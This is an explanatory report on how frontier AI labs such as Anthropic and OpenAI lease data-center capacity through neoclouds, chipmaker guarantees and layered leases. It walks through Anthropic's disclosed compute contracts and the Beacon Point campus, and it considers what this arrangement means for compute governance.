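# Leased compute: how frontier AI labs obtain data-center capacity through neoclouds, chipmaker guarantees and layered leases, and what this means for governance

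## What does it mean to lease compute, and who stands between the chipmaker and the AI lab?

Leased compute is computing capacity that an AI company uses under contract but does not own. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading frontier labs (the companies that develop the most capable AI models), own only a small part of the chips they use to train and run their models, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks who holds AI chips. For the rest, OpenAI has relied mainly on Microsoft, Oracle and a younger company called CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly on Amazon and Google. Labs that belong to a larger company, such as Google DeepMind, mostly use the parent's machines.

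A manufacturer, a landlord, a cloud company, several lenders and a guarantor may stand between the firm that designs a chip and the lab that uses it. Each signs its own contract, and few of them deal with all the others.

### What a frontier model needs

Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers until it performs well. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a user's question. Both take place on AI chips, also called accelerators, which carry out many simple calculations at once. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

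In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips work on one computation and constantly exchange intermediate results, so the network between them matters almost as much as the chips. At a campus in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI, each of eight buildings has room for up to 50,000 Nvidia chips on a single network, according to *Neoclouds*, measuredai's newsletter article on the companies that rent out AI chips. Inference can run on smaller, scattered sites, and users get faster answers when the site is nearby. Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, at most 27% of it on serving customers. Most of the rest went to training, research and internal use.

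The chips also need a building, cooling and a lot of electricity. People usually measure a data center's size by its power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). Epoch AI estimates that a site draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networking and cooling also use electricity. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip since 2023, is rated at 700 watts, so a 100 MW site can run about 70,000 of them.

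The shell of an AI data center costs $8 million to $14 million for each megawatt, and servers and chips bring the total to between $21 million and $31 million, according to *Financing the Data Center Boom*, a memorandum from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (Kohli, Solomakhina and colleagues, 2026). One gigawatt with servers and chips therefore costs $21 billion to $31 billion. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent a total of $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, enough for about 16 to 23 megawatts at those prices.

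Labs rent compute partly for financial reasons, but also because grid connections are slow and chips age quickly. Kohli and colleagues note that projects built in 2022 took five years from connection request to operation, against less than three years in 2008. *What Is the Point of the Neoclouds?* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that even Amazon's cloud division faced delays. It approached a Mississippi utility in April 2023 and wanted power within about twenty months, but transformers alone took forty-eight. A company that already has a connected site can therefore offer labs capacity sooner. Chips have a useful life of around seven years on the usual estimate and as little as three on a pessimistic one, so a lab that rents for a few years leaves the owner with the old hardware.

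In return, the lab pays its suppliers' profit margins and depends on them to deliver. Anthropic warned investors that its ability to build models "depends on our access to enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

### The companies in the chain

The chain starts with the **chip designer**. Nvidia and AMD design chips for sale, while Google and Amazon design them largely for their own data centers and cloud customers. The designer owns the design and much of the software needed to use the chip. It must pay the manufacturer for the production it has ordered, and it earns the difference between that cost and the selling price.

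The **chip manufacturer** for most advanced AI chips is TSMC of Taiwan. It owns the factories, must deliver finished silicon to its customers, and charges them for each wafer, the disc that it cuts into chips. It normally has no part in the later leases. Server makers build the chips into racks. Chip designers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which Epoch AI notes can be a server maker, so their sales records do not always show which company will run the chips.

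The **site developer**, or landlord, provides the land, electricity supply and building shell, but not the computing equipment. It owns the site or holds it on a long ground lease. It earns rent from the tenant, and must deliver the finished building by an agreed date and repay its construction lenders. Many of these leases are triple-net, which means the tenant pays property tax, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent.

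The **cloud operator** fills the building with chips and rents out their computing capacity. It may be a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and, by some counts, Oracle). Or it may be a neocloud, a newer company that mainly rents out AI chips, often in buildings it leases from others. A neocloud typically owns or leases its chips, and owes rent to the landlord, interest to the lenders and working capacity to its customers. Rent and interest can leave it with very little. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Amazon's cloud division made 39.3 cents of operating profit on each dollar of sales in the second quarter of 2026. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, reported less than 6 cents for the third quarter, and its net interest expense of $846 million was four times its operating profit.

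**Lenders** are banks, private credit funds and bond investors. They must provide the agreed money as the work proceeds, and they earn interest. They own a claim on the borrower, usually secured by the chips, the building or the customers' promised payments. CoreWeave pays for most of its construction with this type of debt, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. A lender to such a company therefore studies the customer's finances as closely as the borrower's.

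A **guarantor**, usually a chip designer or a hyperscaler, joins a deal when the lender doubts that the tenant or operator can pay. It owes money only if that company fails, and it need not own any of the project. In return, it may receive shares or warrants (rights to buy shares at a fixed price), and the project may also use its chips. Google has guaranteed leases for the neocloud Fluidstack, and Nvidia has guaranteed part of the rent of another neocloud, Nscale, as measuredai describes.

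The **frontier lab** comes last in the chain. It owns its models and charges people and companies to use them. Much of the chain's borrowing depends on the payments the lab owes. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases, most of them for computing, at $900.9 billion.

One firm can fill several of these roles. Google designs TPUs, runs a cloud, guarantees neocloud leases, owns about 14% of Anthropic and develops models that compete with Anthropic's.

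### Building leases, equipment leases and cloud contracts

Companies lease data-center capacity under three kinds of contract. The contract lengths below come from measuredai for neoclouds' building leases and chip rentals, and from Global Data Center Hub for Anthropic's equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom.

| Contract | What the customer receives | Who owns the chips | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
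| Building lease | Land, power and shell, for its own equipment | The tenant, or a firm that leases chips to the tenant | 10 to 15 years |
| Equipment lease | Chips and servers, to install in a building | The lessor | 5 years |
| Cloud service contract | Working capacity on machines that the operator runs | The cloud operator, or a firm that leases chips to it | 2 to 5 years |

These arrangements differ in what the provider can do when a customer stops paying. Under a building lease, the landlord can recover the building, but the chips inside belong to the tenant or to whoever financed them. An equipment lessor can take back the chips but must then find somewhere to run them. A cloud operator only has to close the customer's account, because the customer never possessed the building or the chips.

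The lengths of the lease and the customer contract also matter. A neocloud with a 15-year building lease and a five-year customer contract needs two more contracts of that length to keep the building filled until the lease ends, probably with new chips each time.

Labs can combine these forms. Forlini reports that under a program called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips itself and places them in dedicated facilities, while its partners find the real estate and power and manage the sites. Anthropic thus takes over part of the cloud operator's role without buying a building.

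### Four credit terms

**Investment grade** is a credit rating of BBB- or Baa3 (depending on the rating agency) or higher. Debt rated lower is called speculative grade, or junk, and carries higher interest rates. CoreWeave paid roughly 5.9% on an investment-grade loan in March 2026, according to measuredai, while a landlord building for CoreWeave borrowed at 9.875%, according to Cape Fear Advisors. On $1 billion of debt, those rates come to about $59 million and $99 million a year in interest. CoreWeave got the lower rate because a contract with Meta backed the loan. A company with weak credit can therefore issue investment-grade debt if a customer with strong credit has promised to pay.

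**Take-or-pay** means the buyer pays for a minimum amount whether or not it uses that amount. One-year rentals of an H100 cost about $2.65 per chip-hour in May 2026. A lab that reserves 10,000 of them for a year at that price owes about $232 million, even if it leaves 4,000 idle. CoreWeave sells most of its capacity on take-or-pay terms, in contracts that averaged about five years at the end of 2025.

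A **backstop** is a stronger company's promise to buy unsold capacity or to cover payments if another company cannot. For example, a neocloud might owe $100 million a year in rent for ten years, with a chipmaker guaranteeing the first five. If the neocloud fails after two years, the chipmaker owes the landlord $300 million for years three through five. No one guarantees the $500 million for the last five years, and the landlord must look for a new tenant.

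A **special purpose vehicle (SPV)** is a company created for one transaction. It keeps its assets, contracts and debt separate from those of its sponsors. Suppose investors put $200 million into an SPV, which borrows $800 million and buys $1 billion of chips to lease to a lab. If the lab stops paying and the chips sell for $500 million, the investors lose their $200 million and the lenders lose $300 million. The lenders cannot pursue the investors' other property unless somebody has guaranteed the debt. The separation is also meant to keep the chips out of reach of a failed sponsor's creditors. Fluidstack holds each of its five US leases in a separate SPV.

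### Where neoclouds came from, and how large they are

Many neoclouds began in cryptocurrency mining, which involves running computers around the clock to earn digital coins. CoreWeave started in 2017 as a mining company called Atlantic Crypto, according to Verdict's *Neoclouds*. When the crypto market cooled, the company already had large numbers of GPUs and people who knew how to run them. Nscale grew out of the bitcoin miner Arkon Energy, and Crusoe started by mining bitcoin in small data centers powered by waste gas from oil wells.

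Other miners, such as TeraWulf and Cipher Mining (now Cipher Digital), became landlords to the neoclouds. Their bitcoin rigs are useless for AI, but AI data centers can use their land and grid connections. Not all neoclouds grew out of mining. Lambda sold GPU hardware to researchers from 2012, and Nebius is what remained of the internet company Yandex after it sold its Russian businesses in 2024.

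The neoclouds are still much smaller than the hyperscalers. In September 2026 *The Economist* put the combined capacity of five listed companies (CoreWeave, Nebius, IREN, Applied Digital and Core Scientific) at about 1.5 to 2.5 GW, compared with 20 to 24 GW for Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. These figures come from a Swedish account of the article, Dagens PS's *Neocloud-jättarna är tungt belånade*. By these figures, the four hyperscalers have 8 to 16 times as much capacity as the five companies.

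The true ratio probably lies toward the lower end, because the bottom of the neocloud range is out of date. CoreWeave alone had more than 1.7 GW of active power on September 30, 2026, up from about 70 MW at the end of 2023. The five companies counted also exclude private ones such as Crusoe, Lambda and Fluidstack. On the other hand, CoreWeave leases about 590 MW from Core Scientific, so adding the two companies' totals would count those megawatts twice. Definitions add more uncertainty. CoreWeave's largest planned site, the Helios campus in Texas, is 526 MW counting only the power that reaches the computers and 800 MW counting everything the site draws.

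Neocloud capacity has been roughly doubling each year, growing much faster than that of the hyperscalers. Hyperscalers also rent from neoclouds. Microsoft supplied about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, renting capacity that its own data centers could not yet provide. But hyperscalers still own far more computing power than neoclouds do. Five of them held 71% of the world's AI computing power in April 2026, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in The Daily Upside's *Neocloud Competition Heats Up As Nebius’ Market Value Rivals Coreweave’s*.

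### Compute governance

Compute governance means using control over AI chips and data centers, or information about them, to regulate AI development. A government might, for example, restrict who can buy chips, or require cloud companies to identify their customers and report very large training runs. Each measure relies on a company that has the relevant control or information, and leasing divides that control and information among several companies.

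The Abilene campus, for example, was developed by Crusoe, which in 2024 sold 92.3% of the joint venture behind it to the real-estate arm of the investment firm Blue Owl. Oracle holds a 15-year lease and supplies and installs the chips, which OpenAI uses. A rule for building owners would apply to Blue Owl and Crusoe, and a rule for cloud companies would apply to Oracle. Only OpenAI decides which models to train there, but Epoch AI's ownership statistics count rented chips as belonging to the cloud company, not the lab.

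## What contracts do frontier labs sign for capacity, and how binding are they?

Frontier labs commit to capacity years ahead, often before the supplier has installed the chips. How firmly a contract binds the lab depends mainly on the minimum payment and on the events that let either side leave. Outsiders used to know these terms only from press releases and suppliers' filings. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and US law required it to describe its main contracts and risks. It disclosed the terms in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26. A week later, its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added third-quarter results and a total for all commitments, which the first version had left blank.

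### Anthropic's contracts with eight suppliers

Tom's Hardware extracted these terms from the October filing.

| Supplier | Hardware | Amount | Term | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google TPUs, under equipment leases | About $161.2 billion in rent, before interest | Five-year leases, the first from 2026 | Only on default |
| Google | Google TPUs | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only on Google's uncured material breach |
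| Amazon | Trainium and other chips | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only on Amazon's uncured material breach |
| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |
| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only on Microsoft's uncured material breach, or for capacity it does not deliver |
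| Nscale | Nvidia Vera Rubin systems | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | On missed delivery or availability targets, or uncured material breach |
| Lambda | Nvidia GPUs | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | On missed delivery milestones or uncured material breach; either side can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda does not secure a building lease in time |
| AMD | Instinct MI450 chips | Expected to exceed $20 billion, with no fixed commitment | First capacity in 2027 | Only on AMD's uncured material breach |

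Amounts marked "at least" are minimums set by take-or-pay terms. Spending reaches an "up to" amount only if the supplier delivers everything and neither side ends the contract early. The Broadcom figure covers only equipment.

Anthropic has also reserved TPU capacity from Google and other providers for delivery between 2028 and 2031. It estimates the cost at $125 billion to $150 billion, depending on how much capacity the providers make available. Anthropic's smaller deals include a twenty-year lease of about 401 MW at a TeraWulf campus in Kentucky and a CoreWeave contract reportedly worth $6.8 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

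### Termination rights

Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon are among the hardest to leave because both set a minimum spend for the whole term. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026), a Reuters report on a confidential September draft of the prospectus, quotes Anthropic as saying, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." If Anthropic used $100 billion of Google's services by July 2033, it would owe Google another $14.5 billion.

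Anthropic can end either contract only if the supplier commits a material breach, meaning a serious failure to perform, and does not fix it after receiving notice. A drop in Claude's sales or a cheaper chip from a competitor does not entitle Anthropic to end either contract.

Neither side can leave the Broadcom leases early, except on default. Anthropic cannot leave the AMD agreement without breaching it either, but the amount it owes depends on how much capacity it takes. Microsoft's contract has the same exit as Google's, plus one for capacity that Microsoft does not deliver.

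Nscale and Lambda accepted more of the risk of delay. Nscale can bill only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. About 85% of the value of Lambda's contract depends on Lambda getting a building lease in time. If they deliver on time, Anthropic is committed until 2033 or 2034. Tom's Hardware calls the Nvidia capacity, apart from Microsoft's, the easiest for Anthropic to leave, but this is true of Nscale and Lambda only while they are late or in breach.

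Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is much less binding. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end. Anthropic expects full delivery in December 2026 and will then pay about $3.1 billion a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Three months at that rate would cost about $9.3 billion, less than 8% of the contract's $120.5 billion ceiling.

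The SpaceX contract has also grown quickly. It was worth nearly $45 billion in May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), and up to $84.5 billion in the September draft. The short notice period makes such increases less risky for Anthropic but also lets SpaceX withdraw the capacity.

### The non-cancellable share

CNA reports that about 80% of the $518 billion in the September draft was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The amounts for Google ($111.1 billion), Amazon ($110 billion), Microsoft ($31.4 billion) and Broadcom ($161.2 billion) account for this share, totaling $413.7 billion. SpaceX and AMD made up the rest of the $518 billion.

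The percentage has to be recalculated for the larger totals that came later. The eight contracts in the October filing total $657 billion, of which the same four suppliers account for $430.6 billion, or 66%. Nscale and Lambda bring the share to 79% if they deliver on time. SpaceX makes up another 18% and AMD 3%.

### Why the published totals differ

News reports have put Anthropic's commitments at anything from $518 billion to $900.9 billion. The totals differ in date and in what they count.

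| Total | Date in 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | September 29 | Six suppliers in the confidential draft |
| $542–567 billion | October 26 | $417 billion of agreements lasting one to 20 years, plus the reserved TPU capacity |
| $782–807 billion | October 26 | The eight contracts in the table of suppliers, plus the reserved TPU capacity |
| $895.4 billion | November 2 | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases |
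| $900.9 billion | November 10 | The same total, updated |

The second row comes from UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026), which summarizes a Fortune article. Tom's Hardware calculated the sum in the third row. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that MarketWatch also arrived at $807 billion, and The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that The New York Times did too.

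Most of the difference between the $518 billion and $807 billion totals comes from what each includes. Nscale and Lambda, which are not among the six suppliers in the Reuters report, add $85.9 billion, and the reserved TPU capacity adds as much as $150 billion. The remaining $53 billion or so comes from larger contracts with SpaceX, Microsoft and Google. The $807 billion total overstates what Anthropic firmly owes because it mixes minimums, maximums and estimates.

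Anthropic's own total of $895.4 billion includes leases and also contracts it signed after September 30. It excludes arrangements without a fixed dollar amount, which could cost another $150 billion to $175 billion, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). The reserved TPU capacity and the AMD agreement probably make up most of that additional cost.

Without those two items, the contracts named in the October filing total $637 billion. At least $258 billion of the $895.4 billion must therefore come from other deals, and more if Anthropic counted the SpaceX contract at less than its full ceiling. Long building leases are a likely source, because Anthropic's commitments run to 2045 and none of the contracts with a stated end date runs past 2036.

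The amendment's table of contractual obligations totals only about $320 billion, of which $313.8 billion is purchase commitments. The gap between this total and $895.4 billion probably consists of leases that had not yet started and contracts signed after the quarter ended. Minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion at the end of June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

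### When the payments fall due

Anthropic owes $69.8 billion of the $895.4 billion within 12 months of September 30, 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The November 10 amendment raised this to $70.7 billion, and the final prospectus kept that figure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). About half of the total, $447.5 billion in the November 2 version, is due by the end of 2030, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Nearly all of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

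After the first year, about $378 billion is due over the 39 months to 2030, an average of $116 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, a pace of $68 billion a year. The first year's payments are about as large as a year's revenue at that pace, and the average annual payment after that is about 70% larger.

Anthropic has enough cash for the near term. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on September 30. The November share sale and a private placement with its business partners raised another $107.3 billion, most of which went to the company. Payments due from late 2027 onward will be harder to make, and Anthropic's ability to make them depends on continued growth.

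Anthropic's customers have made few commitments to match its own commitments to cloud providers. Usage-based sales brought in 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer (*Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026). Kahn (*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026) warns that the cloud commitments could put heavy pressure on margins if demand slows.

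Suppliers are exposed too, because a clause that forbids cancellation does not help them much if the lab runs out of money. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, according to the newsletter writer Zvi. Lenders to the company that will lease Broadcom's equipment to Anthropic have therefore obtained a partial guarantee from Broadcom, as UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026) describes.

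### How Anthropic divides its computing spending

Anthropic usually buys capacity 12 to 18 months in advance because it expects a shortage. It told investors that future demand would be "limited principally by the availability of compute," CNA reports. When demand exceeds the capacity it has bought, it rents more at short notice, at a higher price.

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term capacity, about half of its compute and infrastructure costs for the quarter. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that this spending was the main reason a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter became a $567 million loss in the third. CNN Chile reports that a $2 billion non-cash charge for the company's donation program also contributed.

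Tom's Hardware estimated how Anthropic divided its computing bill in the first half of each year.

| Use | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

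The share for training, research and internal use rose from about half to about two-thirds, while the share for serving customers fell even though revenue grew fourteenfold. One reason is that Anthropic had too few chips to meet demand, and it might have spent more on serving customers if it had had more. Each dollar spent on compute brought in $0.40 of revenue in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. That fell to about $1.72 in the third quarter, when compute costs rose to 58% of revenue.

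Anthropic does not disclose how it divides its chips between research and customers. It manages them as a single pool, so it can move capacity from research to customers without changing any contract. But training less would not reduce the minimum payments it owes Google and Amazon. It would still owe them if a law or an agreement between labs paused its training runs, unless the contracts make an exception for legal restrictions.

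### OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI has not published a comparable list. It filed confidentially for an IPO, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, then said the offering would not take place in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI and its suppliers announced the terms below between March 2025 and February 2026 and may have changed them since.

| Supplier | What the companies announced | Status when announced |
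|---|---|---|
| Oracle | More than $300 billion over five years, for up to 4.5 GW | Signed contract |
| Microsoft | An additional $250 billion of cloud services | Signed contract |
| Amazon | $38 billion over seven years, then another $100 billion over eight | Signed contracts |
| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion | Signed contracts |
| AMD | 6 GW of chips, in stages | Signed agreement without a public dollar amount |
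| Broadcom | 10 GW of chips to OpenAI's design | Term sheet |
| Nvidia | At least 10 GW of systems, and an investment in OpenAI of up to $100 billion | Letter of intent |

The signed contracts with dollar amounts total about $710 billion, compared with Anthropic's total of $900.9 billion. This comparison is rough because the announcements give little detail on minimum payments or cancellation, and Anthropic's total includes many kinds of leases.

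A letter of intent or a term sheet usually records a plan and leaves the binding terms for later. The Nvidia plan, for example, changed within months, and in February 2026 OpenAI announced an Nvidia investment of $30 billion, less than a third of the original maximum. In November 2025, Altman had put OpenAI's total commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That is about twice the sum of the signed contracts, so a large part of the total rested on plans or on agreements without a public price.

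Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion infrastructure project, is also a plan. OpenAI expects to share the cost with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX, according to CNA. The project overlaps with the Oracle contract, so adding the two amounts would count some capacity twice.

### Labs that belong to a data-center owner

Google and Meta allocate their own chips among their AI teams, so the teams need no outside contract with a minimum payment or notice period to use them. The parent company bears the cost and the risk of idle chips. Google can rent out chips it does not need for its own models. Meta also rents some capacity from other companies, including CoreWeave.

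SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, competes with Anthropic and also rents data-center capacity to it. According to SpaceX's IPO prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), the company was training its Grok 5 model at its Colossus II data center while renting capacity there and at the older Colossus site to Anthropic. If SpaceX canceled the contract so that it could use all the chips for Grok, it would give up about $37 billion a year in rent at the full monthly rate. Anthropic would have 90 days to replace capacity that it normally orders 12 to 18 months ahead.

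## How does a single layered lease work, from the landlord to the lab?

The Beacon Point campus in Nueces County, Texas, is an example of a layered lease, in which separate contracts cover the building, the chips and the computing service. Hut 8, a bitcoin miner that now also develops data centers, is building the campus. Nvidia reportedly rents all of it, about 704 MW. The neocloud Lambda plans to install Nvidia chips in about half the space and sell the computing capacity to Anthropic.

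### The contracts in order

Hut 8 started by securing an agreement with the utility AEP Texas for a 1,000 MW grid connection. It originally meant to use the site for American Bitcoin, a bitcoin-mining company it controls. On May 6, 2026, Hut 8 (2026) announced that it had instead leased out 352 MW of IT capacity, meaning power that reaches the computers, for 15 years. In July, it announced a second lease to the same tenant on substantially the same terms. Each is a triple-net lease worth $9.8 billion before renewals.

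Hut 8 described its tenant only as a company rated AA- or higher. The Financial Times and The Wall Street Journal both reported that the tenant is Nvidia, according to BIC Magazine's *Anthropic signs $35B AI cloud deal tied to Texas data center*.

Anthropic signed its contract with Lambda a few weeks after Nvidia took the space. Financial Express' *Anthropic’s $35 billion Lambda Deal*, which summarizes the Journal's report, describes Hut 8 as operating the data center and Lambda as buying the chips and selling the computing service. Nvidia is also a shareholder in Lambda. It took part in Lambda's $480 million funding round in February 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *Anthropic’s $35B Lambda Deal*.

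| Contract | Known terms | Undisclosed terms |
|---|---|---|
| Investors lend to a Hut 8 subsidiary | $4.25 billion at 6.129% for the first building, with half-yearly repayments from May 2030 to November 2042 | The size of each repayment |
| Hut 8 leases the buildings to Nvidia | Two 15-year leases, $19.6 billion in total | Nvidia's rights if a building is late |
| Nvidia provides space to Lambda | Lambda is to use about 350 MW | Rent, length, and any share of Lambda's revenue |
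| Nvidia sells chips to Lambda | Lambda buys and installs them | Price, payment dates, and who lends Lambda the money |
| Lambda sells capacity to Anthropic | $34.9 billion over about six years | Monthly price, prepayments, and any guarantee |

The evidence for these contracts varies. Hut 8 has published the main terms of its leases and debt, and Anthropic's filing with the US securities regulator confirms the amount of the Lambda contract. The link between Hut 8's leases and the Lambda contract comes from press reports based partly on unnamed sources. It is very likely correct, because the $35 billion reported for the Texas site matches the $34.9 billion in the filing.

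Press reports do not identify which of the two buildings Anthropic will use or who will use the other. Nvidia may need the other building for its own work. In November 2026, the company reported $102 billion of commitments for cloud services and data-center leases and said these commitments support its research and development, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026).

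### The rent

The two leases total $19.6 billion over 180 months, or about $109 million a month. Divided by 704,000 kilowatts, that is about $155 per kilowatt per month.

This is an average, because the rent rises by 3% a year. If the increases start in the second year, the rent is about $125 per kilowatt per month in the first year and $189 in the last. The rent covers a finished building with power and cooling, but not chips or electricity.

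Hut 8 has since leased a different site directly to a frontier lab, which it has not named. The lease is worth $7.2 billion over 18 years and is supported by about 200 MW of utility capacity, according to The Block's *Hut 8 signs 18-year, $7.2 billion data center lease* (2026). Utility capacity is all the power a site can draw from the grid, so it is larger than IT capacity. The lab pays about $167 per kilowatt of utility capacity per month, compared with $109 at Beacon Point. The longer term, with more annual increases, explains only a small part of the difference. The lab may be paying more for speed, since the site already has power and Hut 8 expects to finish it in the second quarter of 2027. The lab may also have weaker credit than Nvidia.

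### How much of Anthropic's price pays for the building

Kitson (2026), in *Anthropic signs $35bn computing deal with start-up backed by Nvidia*, reports, citing a source, that the Lambda contract lasts six years. This fits Anthropic's filing, in which its Lambda commitments run into 2034. Hut 8 expects to deliver the first data hall in the third quarter of 2027 and the first hall of the second building in the second quarter of 2028, so six-year terms starting on those dates would end in 2033 and 2034.

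Anthropic's $34.9 billion over six years comes to about $5.8 billion a year. Half of the average yearly rent that Nvidia pays on the campus is about $653 million, or 11% of Anthropic's yearly payment. Anthropic therefore pays about nine times as much for working capacity as Nvidia pays for the building that houses it. During the six years of Anthropic's contract, the rent share is closer to 10%, because the rent is lower in the early years.

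The rest covers chips, electricity, staff, interest and profit. Lambda's costs are not public, but Nscale plans to spend an estimated $21 billion to $22 billion on about 460 MW of computing equipment for a similar project in West Virginia. At the same cost per megawatt, 352 MW of equipment would cost about $16 billion to $17 billion. The table below spreads that cost evenly over six years. It also assumes that Lambda pays Nvidia the same rent that Nvidia pays Hut 8, that electricity costs $50 per megawatt-hour, and that the site draws 500 MW all year.

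| Part of the price | Estimated cost a year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Building | $0.65 billion | 11% |
| Chips and other computing equipment | $2.7–2.8 billion | 46–48% |
| Electricity | $0.2 billion | 4% |
| Interest, staff, maintenance, taxes and profit | $2.1–2.3 billion | 37–39% |

The amount in the last row is before interest, which would be $1.6 billion in the first year if Lambda borrowed $16 billion at 10%. The estimate also treats the chips as worthless after six years, so Lambda would earn more if it could still rent them out or sell them then.

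These figures may also explain why Nvidia would take on the lease. Nvidia commits to $9.8 billion of rent over 15 years for one building, but filling that building could require $16 billion or more of equipment, much of it from Nvidia.

### The lease that Lambda still needs

Nvidia leases the building from Hut 8, so Lambda needs its own agreement to use it, presumably a sublease from Nvidia. According to Anthropic's filing, either side can end $34.9 billion of the Lambda contract if Lambda does not secure a lease for the facility in time.

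The analyst Nick Patience wrote on November 19, 2026 that Lambda had missed a lease deadline, so Anthropic may now end that part of the contract. Anthropic's prospectus still listed about $41.3 billion with Lambda, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B*, so neither side appears to have ended that part by then. Without that part, worth $34.9 billion, about $6.4 billion would remain.

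The cause of the delay is not public, but Nvidia and Lambda may not have agreed on the rent or on Nvidia's share of the revenue. In July, Nvidia announced a program that gives neoclouds credit support in return for a share of their cloud revenue, but it has reportedly paused parts of the program. According to Financial Express, it is unclear whether the Lambda deal falls under the program.

Both companies have reasons to keep the contract. Anthropic is short of capacity and paid high prices for short-term rentals in the third quarter. For Lambda, the contract is worth almost three times as much as the company itself. Investors had discussed valuing Lambda at $12 billion or more, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic seals $44 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda*. But while either company can still leave, Anthropic can ask for a lower price, and Lambda can withdraw without breaching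 the contract if it cannot pay for the chips.

If either side left, Nvidia would still have its leases with Hut 8. It could offer the space to another cloud company, use it for its own research, or look for a way to supply Anthropic without Lambda. Hut 8 still counted Beacon Point among its contracted sites on December 1, according to IBTimes Australia's *Hut 8 Shares Jump*.

### If Hut 8 delivers late

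Anthropic can leave the Lambda contract if Lambda misses its delivery milestones. Lambda cannot meet them without a building, so it could lose Anthropic as a customer because of a construction delay, even if it has done nothing wrong. It might already have paid for chips it had nowhere to install. The sublease would determine whether Lambda could recover any of that money from Nvidia.

Nvidia probably owes no rent on a data hall until Hut 8 delivers it, as is usual for a new building. It is unclear from the published terms whether Nvidia could also claim compensation or cancel the lease if delivery is late. Hut 8 has hired the engineering firm Jacobs to manage construction, under a contract worth several billion dollars, according to the law firm King & Spalding. That contract may require Jacobs to pay some of the cost of a delay, but its terms are private.

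The lenders have some protection against a short delay. Beacon Point DC LLC, the Hut 8 subsidiary that issued the $4.25 billion of notes, owes about $260 million of interest a year, starting in November 2026. It set aside part of the borrowed money for these payments and does not have to start repaying principal until May 2030, more than two years after the first hall is due.

A delay long enough to use up the reserves would hurt Hut 8 first and then the lenders. The notes are non-recourse, so the lenders cannot pursue Hut 8 itself for repayment, but they can take over the subsidiary and nearly everything it owns, including the unfinished building. Hut 8 would then lose its investment in the project, and the lenders would lose money if the project was worth less than the debt.

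Hut 8 says Moody's rated the notes Baa2. This is investment grade, but five notches below AA-, which Hut 8 gives as its tenant's minimum rating. The difference probably reflects construction risk, since the tenant's credit does not help the lenders much if the building is never finished.

### If Lambda becomes insolvent

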